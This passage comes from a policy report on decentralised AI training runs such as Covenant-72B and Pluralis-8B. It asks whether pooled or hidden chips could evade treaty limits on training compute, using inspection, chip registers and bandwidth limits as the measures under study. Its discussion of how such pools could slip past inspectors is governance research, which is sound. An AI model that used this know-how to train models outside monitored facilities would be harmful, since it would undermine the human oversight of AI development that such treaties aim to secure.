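Pluralis supplied a large part of this. Its eight cards in the first stage and 16 in the last were rated at 12,091 trillion FLOP/s in total, or 30 per cent of the pool. It also kept four cards in each of the five middle stages. Avraham and colleagues do not give the speed of these 20 separately, but if these cards matched Pluralis's others, at about 504 trillion FLOP/s each, they added another 10,080 trillion and brought Pluralis's share to about 56 per cent.

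That leaves about 17,580 trillion FLOP/s for the contributors, the equivalent of 18 H100s. The average across 60 cards is 293 trillion, which is plausible for the mix of card models. About 60 outside contributors together therefore had roughly the rated capacity of one Covenant peer.

Pluralis's pool ran at 24 per cent of its rated speed. Cards in the first and last stages ran at 36 to 39 per cent, while those in the middle stages, most of them on ordinary internet connections, ran at 19 to 22 per cent. Pluralis had put more cards in the middle stages than it needed so that the run would not slow down when cards left.

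Avraham and colleagues also compared the run with a cluster of H100s training Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. For each unit of rated speed, the pool processed 63 per cent as many tokens as the cluster, so about 25 H100s in one place could have done the same work. The comparison leaves out the computers that ran about 745 trainers, which are programs that carried the data from each stage to the next and need no graphics card.

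Faster cards did not always complete more work. The L40S averaged 108 small batches a minute, compared with 95 for the RTX PRO 6000, which has a much higher rated speed. Contributors with the shortest delays completed 98 batches, and those with the longest completed 58. Bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference. The effect of delay is hard to measure exactly because the L40S cards also tended to have the shortest delays.

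### Joining and leaving

Pluralis trained the model on its own cards for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps and then opened the run to the public. It admitted about 60 contributors at a time to limit the number of copies of each stage. The places filled within two days and stayed full for the remaining five weeks.

Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, counting repeat visits by the same node. A node left about every 80 minutes, and the average stay was roughly three days. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had about 160 times as many chips but less than half as many interruptions a day.

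A new node had to catch up before it could contribute fully. It first downloaded a saved copy of its stage, which was usually out of date by the time the download finished. For the next 400 steps it received the other nodes' averages without contributing anything. For another 100 steps it processed real data, but the other nodes still did not use its parameters. At about 50 seconds per step, these 500 steps took almost seven hours, or nearly a tenth of an average stay. Volunteers on Folding@home could do useful work from their first work unit.

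The run survived some large drops in participation. Around step 40,000 many contributors left at once, perhaps because of a fault at a company that rented out their machines. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps, without any action by the organisers.

In separate tests on a model with about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues deliberately made nodes fail. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected nodes completed each exchange, and recovered after the faulty nodes had gone. So a node in Pluralis's system shuts itself down if it fails in two out of three consecutive exchanges.

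The evidence that churn did no lasting harm is good for the first 27,000 of the run's 60,000 steps. Pluralis's comparison run in a data centre, which had a slightly lower loss, stopped at that point, so the later steps have no comparison. Pluralis had set its training schedule for 154,900 steps, which would have taken more than three months at the same speed.

### Controlling admission

Pluralis relied mainly on checking contributors before they joined. A server called the Authorizer required each contributor to log in and checked that their machine met the requirements, could be reached by the other machines, and was running an unmodified copy of the software. It then assigned the machine to whichever stage most needed another machine.

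The Authorizer also gave each node a signed digital pass, which other nodes could verify without contacting the server. Each pass expired after a short time, so Pluralis could exclude a misbehaving node by refusing to renew its pass. Nodes also shut themselves down if they produced invalid numbers or lost their connection.

This is weaker protection against a skilled attacker than Gauntlet's test of each update. Owners control their own computers, and one who fooled the software check could send plausible but wrong results. Exchanging only 5 per cent of the parameters at a time would limit the immediate damage but not prevent it. The run finished without an obvious attack, which may only mean that no skilled attacker tried.

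### What stayed central

Neither project could have run on contributors' machines alone. Covenant AI chose the model, prepared the training text and changed the settings when progress slowed. Peers exchanged their updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and the validator determined whose work counted. After the pooled run, Covenant AI separately did the final training that turned the model into a chatbot.

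Pluralis kept even more under its control. It ran the first and last stages, the Authorizer, the monitoring and the storage for saved copies. Only its own nodes calculated the averages, because a contributor who left partway through would have spoiled the exchange for everyone in the stage. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

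Pluralis could have assembled the complete model at any time, because it had GPUs in all seven stages and regularly saved copies of the stages. Splitting a model among contributors is supposed to prevent anyone from holding all of it, but in this run it kept the complete model only from the contributors, who saw just the middle stages.

An inspector who knew about either run would have had a few obvious places to look. Shutting down the validator or the Authorizer would at least have interrupted training, though someone with the software could have set up a replacement.

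### Why people contributed

Covenant's peers were most likely motivated by money. At $50 an hour, eight B200s cost $1,200 a day, or about $96,000 for the 80 days the run needed. Hardly anyone would donate that much, so most peers presumably expected to earn more in TAO than they spent. Lidin and colleagues partly credit the rewards for how quickly new peers replaced those who left, but they do not report what anyone earned.

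A pool that depends on a token can suffer when the token loses value, as Ethereum's miners found. Covenant AI had organised the largest training run on Bittensor, whose token is TAO. BlockEden.xyz reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, left Bittensor on 10 April 2026, sold about $10 million worth of TAO and accused one of the network's co-founders of controlling it centrally. The price of TAO fell by 20 to 28 per cent. Other members then restarted Covenant's projects from the published code, so the network continued without the team.

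Pluralis appeals to shared ownership. In a July 2024 essay, its founder, Alexander Long, said he wanted an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" rival to the large AI companies. Avraham and colleagues hoped that contributors would one day own the models they trained together. In the meantime, a public website showed contributors their scores and ranked them, much as BOINC does with credit.

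Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators, many of them strangers, for seeing the importance of the project. They did not survey the operators, so their account of the motive is a guess. Some operators may have believed in the cause, and others may have been curious or hoped for a later reward.

Interest was high for a run with 60 places but low by the standards of earlier pools. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests to join and turned away 99.98 per cent of them, mostly because the run was full. Nearly all the requests were repeated attempts by the same machines. They came from only 612 internet addresses, 208 of which got in at least once. If all 612 had joined at the same time with one average card each, they would have supplied the equivalent of about 180 H100s.

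Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, argued that pools with financial incentives could assemble more computing power than any company, and pointed to Bitcoin, whose miners drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. Pluralis-8B was not a proper test of this claim, because it capped the number of participants and did not pay them as mining does. Covenant-72B did pay, but its organisers still had to extend the schedule because too few peers took part.

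### Larger models

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but received very little training. Macrocosmos divided the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each on 48 rented A100s in five American data centres. Together, the cards had about the same rated performance as 15 H100s. According to Cruz, training ran about 65 per cent as fast as it would have with all the cards in one place, not counting the pauses to combine the copies.

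Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money, by which time the model had seen 1.1 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion for a model of this size. Processing that many at Orion's 9,000 tokens a second would take seven years. Cruz presents the run as a test of the system, and it shows that slow links can carry the traffic of a model this large. But the test was easier than Pluralis-8B's because Orion's run used identical cards and fast connections and had no outside contributors.

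After Covenant AI left Bittensor, the members who had restarted its main project announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026. It is unclear whether the run took place, and Covenant-72B still appears to be the largest pooled pretraining run completed.

The most ambitious open run of late 2026 did not recruit contributors in this way. In September the research organisation Open Athena began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them used for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula this takes about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The run is open in that anyone can follow its progress and inspect its code.

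## How much AI compute could be pooled, and what that means for counting chips

Covenant-72B, the largest pooled pretraining run completed so far, used about 135 data-centre chips. Folding@home pooled hundreds of thousands of graphics cards, and Ethereum mining pooled millions. Anyone designing an agreement that counts AI chips needs some idea of how closely training pools could approach those numbers. Kryś and colleagues left the question to future work in July 2025, and Epoch AI published an answer that December.

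### Epoch AI's estimate

The argument has five steps:

1. The largest open training network, Covenant AI's, ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s. One of the largest AI data centres could train at about 3 × 10^20, some 300 times as fast.
2. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A network that held that speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly what GPT-4 took.
3. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would build an AI site drawing about a gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.
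4. Open networks might therefore become 30 to 3,000 times as fast as they were. With longer runs, they could train models on 50 to 5,000 times as much computation.
5. Pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and the largest runs of any kind about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, pools would need another five and a half years to catch up.

Five and a half years from December 2025 is mid-2031, so Epoch AI concluded that pools would not catch up this decade. That conclusion is more reliable than the numbers used to reach it.

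The range of 30 to 3,000 does not match the starting speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Covenant AI's network. Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times that speed, and a site that performs 3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days is about 400 times as fast. The range would fit a network about a tenth as fast as Covenant AI's. Covenant-72B's settings imply that the peers whose work counted reached only about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the range may be more accurate than the starting speed.

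Epoch AI also writes that the current rate of growth could last 3 to 6 years. At 20-fold a year, 50-fold growth takes 1.3 years and 5,000-fold growth takes 2.8, so pools would reach the upper limit in late 2028. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the frontier grew 5-fold a year, it would reach about 5 × 10^28 by late 2028, still 16 times as much as the biggest pool.

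Epoch AI also considered idle AI chips. It counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, with less than 2 per cent of them at the largest site, but did not estimate how many of the rest their owners would lend. BOINC's experience suggests that owners would lend very few. Its volunteers supplied less than 0.04 per cent of the world's desktop and laptop computers, and the same share of the AI chips would be about 5,500 H100-equivalents.

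### Folding@home as a training pool

The Folding@home figure needs several corrections, some upward and some downward. Using the stricter count of active devices and native FLOP/s lowers the peak from 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s to about 0.53 × 10^18. Over 100 days, that gives 4.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI also assumed that the volunteers' machines would train at full speed throughout, but that the large data centre would run at only 30 per cent of its rated speed. Pluralis's pool reached 24 per cent. If slow links had cut the Folding@home machines' speed by three-quarters, the total would have been about 1.1 × 10^24, just above the draft treaty's limit. There is also no evidence that the pool stayed at its peak for 100 days.

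Newer hardware raises the estimate. The cards that outside contributors brought to Pluralis-8B averaged about 293 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Folding@home had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak, and that many cards at the Pluralis-8B average would have the rated speed of 83,000 H100s. At 24 per cent utilisation, they would perform 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days, eight times Epoch AI's figure. But most volunteers don't own such expensive cards, and Pluralis received requests from only 612 internet addresses.

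Depending on the assumptions, a pool with as many cards as Folding@home's could perform from 10^24 to 10^26 operations. It doesn't follow that the cards could train one model together. Nobody has tried that with close to 280,000 nodes, and researchers have measured the losses from adding nodes only up to a few dozen.

### What the $30 billion stands for

Epoch AI got the value of Bitcoin's equipment from a mining company, IREN. In late 2024 IREN put the cost of adding 1 EH/s (10^18 guesses per second) at $30 million, and the whole network was making about 943 EH/s. The $30 million breaks down as follows:

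- mining machines: 1 million TH/s × $18.90 = $18.9 million
- sites and power supply: 15 megawatts × $750,000 = $11.25 million

Across the network, the machines come to about $18 billion and the sites to $10.6 billion. The machines are useless for AI. The sites, which supply about 14 gigawatts on IREN's figures, could be useful, but only to someone who bought new chips for them. Inspectors can also find buildings of that size.

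So Bitcoin is good evidence of how much people will invest when a network pays them, but weak evidence of how much hardware is available for AI. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would cost roughly $240 billion, including buildings. At that price, $30 billion would buy about 1.25 gigawatts, or somewhat more than a million H100-equivalents.

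If the chips' owners wanted their $30 billion back within four years, the pool would have to pay them $7.5 billion a year, not counting electricity. Just before the Merge, Ethereum paid its miners at about that rate, or $20 million a day, by issuing new coins that other people wanted to buy. Training pools have had no comparable source of money. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Renting the servers whose work counted towards Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.6 million for the whole run.

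A training project can't assume that it will get a pool as large as Bitcoin's for free. A pool like Bitcoin's is large and lasting but needs billions of dollars a year, and a free one like Folding@home's is smaller and probably brief.

### A trend built on small runs

Growth of 20-fold a year is easier from a low base. Epoch AI reports that pooled runs grew 600,000-fold after 2020, to between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. This implies that the earliest runs used between 10^17 and 10^18 operations. A single H100 at its rated speed performs 10^18 operations in 17 minutes. The early experiments were small because researchers were testing methods, and much of the growth since then came from their decision to attempt serious runs.

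The trend has already faltered. Consilience's first run, in 2025, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The largest pooled run completed in 2026, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23, whereas twenty-fold growth would have meant about 6 × 10^24. One slow year doesn't prove that growth has stopped, and a single well-funded run could restore the trend. But growth this uneven makes any extrapolation to 2031 unreliable.

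### The Ethereum fleet in H100-equivalents

Ethereum mining is a closer comparison than Bitcoin, because its miners used graphics cards, and some of those can train AI models. Any conversion to H100-equivalents has to assume a mix of cards. Suppose half were RX 580s and half were RTX 3070s. Their average speed would be 45 million guesses per second, the same as the estimated average for the whole fleet. One H100 has the rated 16-bit speed of about 160 RX 580s or 24 RTX 3070s, so the average card would be worth:

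(1/160 + 1/24) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.024 H100-equivalents

The 12 to 20 million cards then come to between 290,000 and 480,000 H100-equivalents. This total depends considerably on the mix of cards. If RX 580s had supplied the network's entire 900 TH/s, they would have come to about 194,000 H100-equivalents, while RTX 3070s would have come to about 615,000.

The used-card dealer Bitpro estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of these cards could be retooled for AI. With the assumed mix of cards, that would be 14,000 to 72,000 H100-equivalents. The suitable cards were presumably among the better ones, and if all of them were RTX 3070s, the total would be 25,000 to 125,000 H100-equivalents.

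| | H100-equivalents | Share of AI chips sold worldwide by end of 2025 | Compared with the largest AI site in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mining cards | 290,000 to 480,000 | 1.4 to 2.4% | 38 to 63% |
| Suitable cards, average mix | 14,000 to 72,000 | 0.07 to 0.4% | 2 to 9% |
| Suitable cards, all RTX 3070s | 25,000 to 125,000 | 0.1 to 0.6% | 3 to 16% |

The world total in the table is about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI thinks about 16 million were running at the end of 2025. The largest site is Meta's Prometheus, with about 760,000, according to Epoch AI.

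The comparison slightly disadvantages the mining cards. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed, while the figures for the cards use 16-bit speed, as the draft treaty does. An RTX 3070 is about twice as fast relative to an H100 at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so the fleet's nominal total could be almost twice as high. However, the card's 8-bit arithmetic handles only whole numbers, which work well for running models but much less well for training them.

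Few of even the suitable cards would meet Pluralis-8B's memory requirement. On that test, the fleet's contribution falls almost to zero.

### Where the world's AI chips are

The largest AI data centres have quickly outgrown the mining fleet. In August 2024 the biggest had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, far fewer than the fleet's nominal total. The size of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, passing 290,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 480,000 in early 2026. Epoch AI expected several sites to reach about a million in the second half of 2026.

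In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest, with 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The Ethereum fleet drew more than twice as much power, 2.44 gigawatts including cooling, but had at most about half the rated speed.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This helps an inspector who starts from owners. Locating each chip is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, but had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. That search covered only large facilities, so a government with access to company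 records should do far better.

Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit, not an estimate of how many chips are hidden. That many chips would still have at least eight times the computing power of the suitable mining cards.

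These counts also leave out gaming cards, because Epoch AI bases its Nvidia figures on the company's data-centre sales. Kryś and colleagues asked for an estimate of how much computing power people could pool from consumer cards and small clusters, but nobody seems to have published one.

### How the training limit changes the answer

Whether a remainder is small enough to ignore depends on what the agreement forbids. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set training limits that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25. Anthony Aguirre would set the limit at 10^27, as would Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

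One H100-equivalent running at 24 per cent utilisation, the figure for Pluralis's pool, performs about 2 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. The table shows how many H100-equivalents working together would reach each limit in that time.

| Training limit | H100-equivalents for a 100-day run | Share of AI chips sold by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 490 | 0.002% |
| 10^25 | 4,900 | 0.02% |
| 10^27 | 490,000 | 2.4% |

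Inspectors could overlook 1 per cent of the world's chips and still be fairly safe with a limit of 10^27, but they would have to account for practically all of them with a limit of 10^24. The suitable mining cards, equivalent to 14,000 to 125,000 H100s, would exceed the two lower limits and fall well short of the highest. The whole mining fleet, even at its nominal value, would barely have reached 10^27.

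The table overstates the danger in one respect, because the limits count all operations, including those that scattered nodes waste. A pool could exceed the 10^24-operation limit and still produce a weaker model than a data centre would with the same computation.

Miotti and colleagues would also limit speed, banning any system above 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre would set the limit at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. Today's largest sites exceed both limits. A group that needed 490,000 H100-equivalents to reach 10^27 FLOP in 100 days would also exceed both if inspectors counted its scattered machines as one system.

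### Why an agreement might ignore small lots

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make the fullest case for leaving small holdings alone. They study a proposed device inside AI chips that would report or restrict what the chips do. Older chips and gaming cards would lack the device, so Aarne and Petrie had to consider how much harm someone could do with that hardware.

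They think it unlikely that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time. They would exempt consumer graphics cards, arguing that there are too few to matter and that a buyer who collected enough to matter would be conspicuous. Intelligence agencies and inspectors would probably notice a government or a large company using them in bulk. Restrictions on new cards would also do little about the millions people already own.

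The mining figures mostly support this. The cards used for mining, perhaps the largest pool of graphics cards ever, had only about 2 per cent of the nominal capacity of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The pool was also very visible because of its effect on card prices and electricity use.

Cost is another reason for confidence. Scattered chips do less useful work than the same chips in one place, so a pool needs more of them. Epoch AI expects leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford something better. That leaves smaller organisations, which have less money for the extra hardware.

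Open pools also have to advertise because they depend on strangers joining, so they can hardly hide from inspectors who can also join. Researchers at Epoch AI could compile a history of pooled runs from public sources.

Heim and Pilz add, in Transformer, that cloud companies know who rents large amounts of their computing power, and could share this information to identify a customer who splits a training run among several of them. They also argue that anyone linking many small sites would have to lay large amounts of fibre-optic cable, which governments would notice. This second argument was a good one when applied to ordinary synchronised training, but it is much weaker now that Covenant AI has trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

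### Why it might not

Modern cards are much more powerful than the ones miners used. The average contributor's card in Pluralis-8B had a rated speed seven times that of an RTX 3070 and almost 50 times that of an RX 580. Ten million such cards would equal about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. There may not be ten million of them, since they are near the top of the range and some are workstation or data-centre models. But the performance of today's expensive cards will become ordinary, so the mining fleet's 2 per cent is a poor guide to how much compute gamers will own in 2030.

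Pools also need less bandwidth than they used to. This affects inspection as well as training, because limiting the bandwidth between a data centre's chips is one way to prevent it from training new models while still letting it run existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that methods such as DiLoCo and compression can be combined, and that the savings directly affect whether such limits would work. Scher and colleagues include bandwidth limits among their tools for inspectors, but their draft would also restrict research on training methods that could work outside monitored facilities.

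Some kinds of AI work hardly need links between machines. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now stop people from using these models. Their draft would instead limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for new ones, so reaching it would take a tenth of the hardware. Much of that further training is reinforcement learning, which scattered machines do well. The Transformer article ends with the concern that reinforcement learning could remove the features that make large training runs easy to monitor.

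Running a model is easier still. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for running them to speed up the development of superintelligence much. If later open models are capable enough, small collections of chips will matter even if their owners never train anything.

### A moving frontier or a frozen one

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an agreement is for. Aarne and Petrie want to govern the most powerful models of the day. They expect better algorithms to help everyone, which would leave whoever has the most computing power ahead and able to use that lead to develop defences. On this view, a pool with a thousandth of the frontier's computing power is tolerable even if its models improve every year.

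Epoch AI forecasts that pools will not catch up with the leading companies this decade, but it assumes that those companies keep increasing their training compute 5-fold a year. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop that growth. Covenant-72B, which was trained on pooled hardware, already used almost half the computation that the draft would allow, so a pool would have to grow only about twofold to match the largest permitted run.

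Better algorithms make this harder. If researchers halve the computation that an ability requires, a pool of fixed size can do what once took a pool twice its size. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that governments will have to lower their limits over time, while better chips and low-bandwidth training make each limit harder to enforce. They find that tracking new chips and monitoring known sites still work fairly well at lower limits, and that searching for unknown sites fails first.

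Small lots therefore matter much more under a treaty that freezes the frontier than under one that regulates the leaders. A remainder of a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents could be harmless when only the leaders are regulated but enough to make a freeze fail.

### Strangers' machines and one owner's sites

Volunteers, miners and the contributors to Covenant-72B brought their own hardware to a pool that someone else had set up. A company or government that owns many sites faces a different problem. Kryś and colleagues would call training across such sites "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for pools to which a community contributes.

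A single owner does not need to recruit participants, pay them rewards that compete with mining, or guard against cheating. It can buy identical chips and run them for as long as it likes, so few of them drop out. The low turnout in open training runs is therefore weak evidence about what one determined owner could do.

Leading companies already train across several sites. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI worked out how far this could go, with a plan for 23 data centres in the eastern United States that together draw 10 gigawatts. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters by ordinary data parallelism, exchanging every change at every step:

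- Each step would process about 1.1 billion tokens and take 4.8 seconds.
- The changes, at 16 bits each, come to about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. A link carrying 6 × 10^15 bits per second would move them in about 0.19 seconds.
- Light would take another 0.024 seconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of cable.

The exchange would add less than 5 per cent to the time each step takes, so a 100-day run would take less than five days longer. The cables and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of the data centres and chips.

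The links in this plan are a hundred million times as fast as a home connection. The plan shows that distance alone is no obstacle for an owner with enough money, but not that the sites could be small. The smallest would draw 300 megawatts, and inspectors would find every one of them.

An owner with many small sites would fall between this plan and an open pool. They would control their own machines but have slower links. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that a limit on computing power per site leaves a gap for this kind of arrangement, and recommends adding a memory limit, chip registers, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

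The owner has to keep its sites unnoticed rather than recruit participants. It must buy the chips from sellers who keep records. It also needs premises, electricity and staff at every location, and anyone who works there might reveal the site. Heim and Pilz's point about purchases applies fully here, at least to a private company. A government is harder to check because it could influence the companies that hold the records. Scher and colleagues concede that collecting declared chips in monitored buildings may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines the process at home.

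Of the older pools, the closest to this case is underground Bitcoin mining in China after the 2021 ban, but even that isn't a good test, because the machines belonged to many different people and never had to work together.

### What treaty drafts would do about small lots

Scher and colleagues' draft also covers quantities of chips below its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice new clusters. The draft does not require governments to register every chip, because Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. They admit that a limit of 16 will be hard to enforce and that it may have to fall to 8.

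The draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware designed for something else that people can effectively repurpose, so it could apply to graphics cards. An owner would reach the draft's limit on speed with 384 RTX 3070s or about 2,560 RX 580s. The draft also sets a limit on memory of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s, which an owner would reach with 160 cards of 8 gigabytes each. A hall with more than 26 six-card mining rigs would therefore count as a cluster, whichever of the two cards it used. A gamer or a hobbyist with a few rigs would be far below both limits.

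The draft counts broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. This would keep them from going untracked, as the mining cards did after September 2022. Owners would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

Aarne and Petrie favour a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a register is cheap and makes it easier to add controls later. For consumer cards they suggest only light measures, such as asking distributors to show that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. They also propose a small tax on consumer chips with fast networking or few limits on what they can run, so that most new consumer chips would be more like those in games consoles.

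Untracked data-centre chips would become less of a problem over time. A few companies make nearly all the advanced processors and memory, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that governments would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Epoch AI puts the typical working life of a data-centre chip at 3 to 6 years, so an untracked stock would shrink as its chips failed and its owners could not replace them. The stock of consumer cards would not shrink in the same way if an agreement exempted them, because shops would keep selling new and faster ones.
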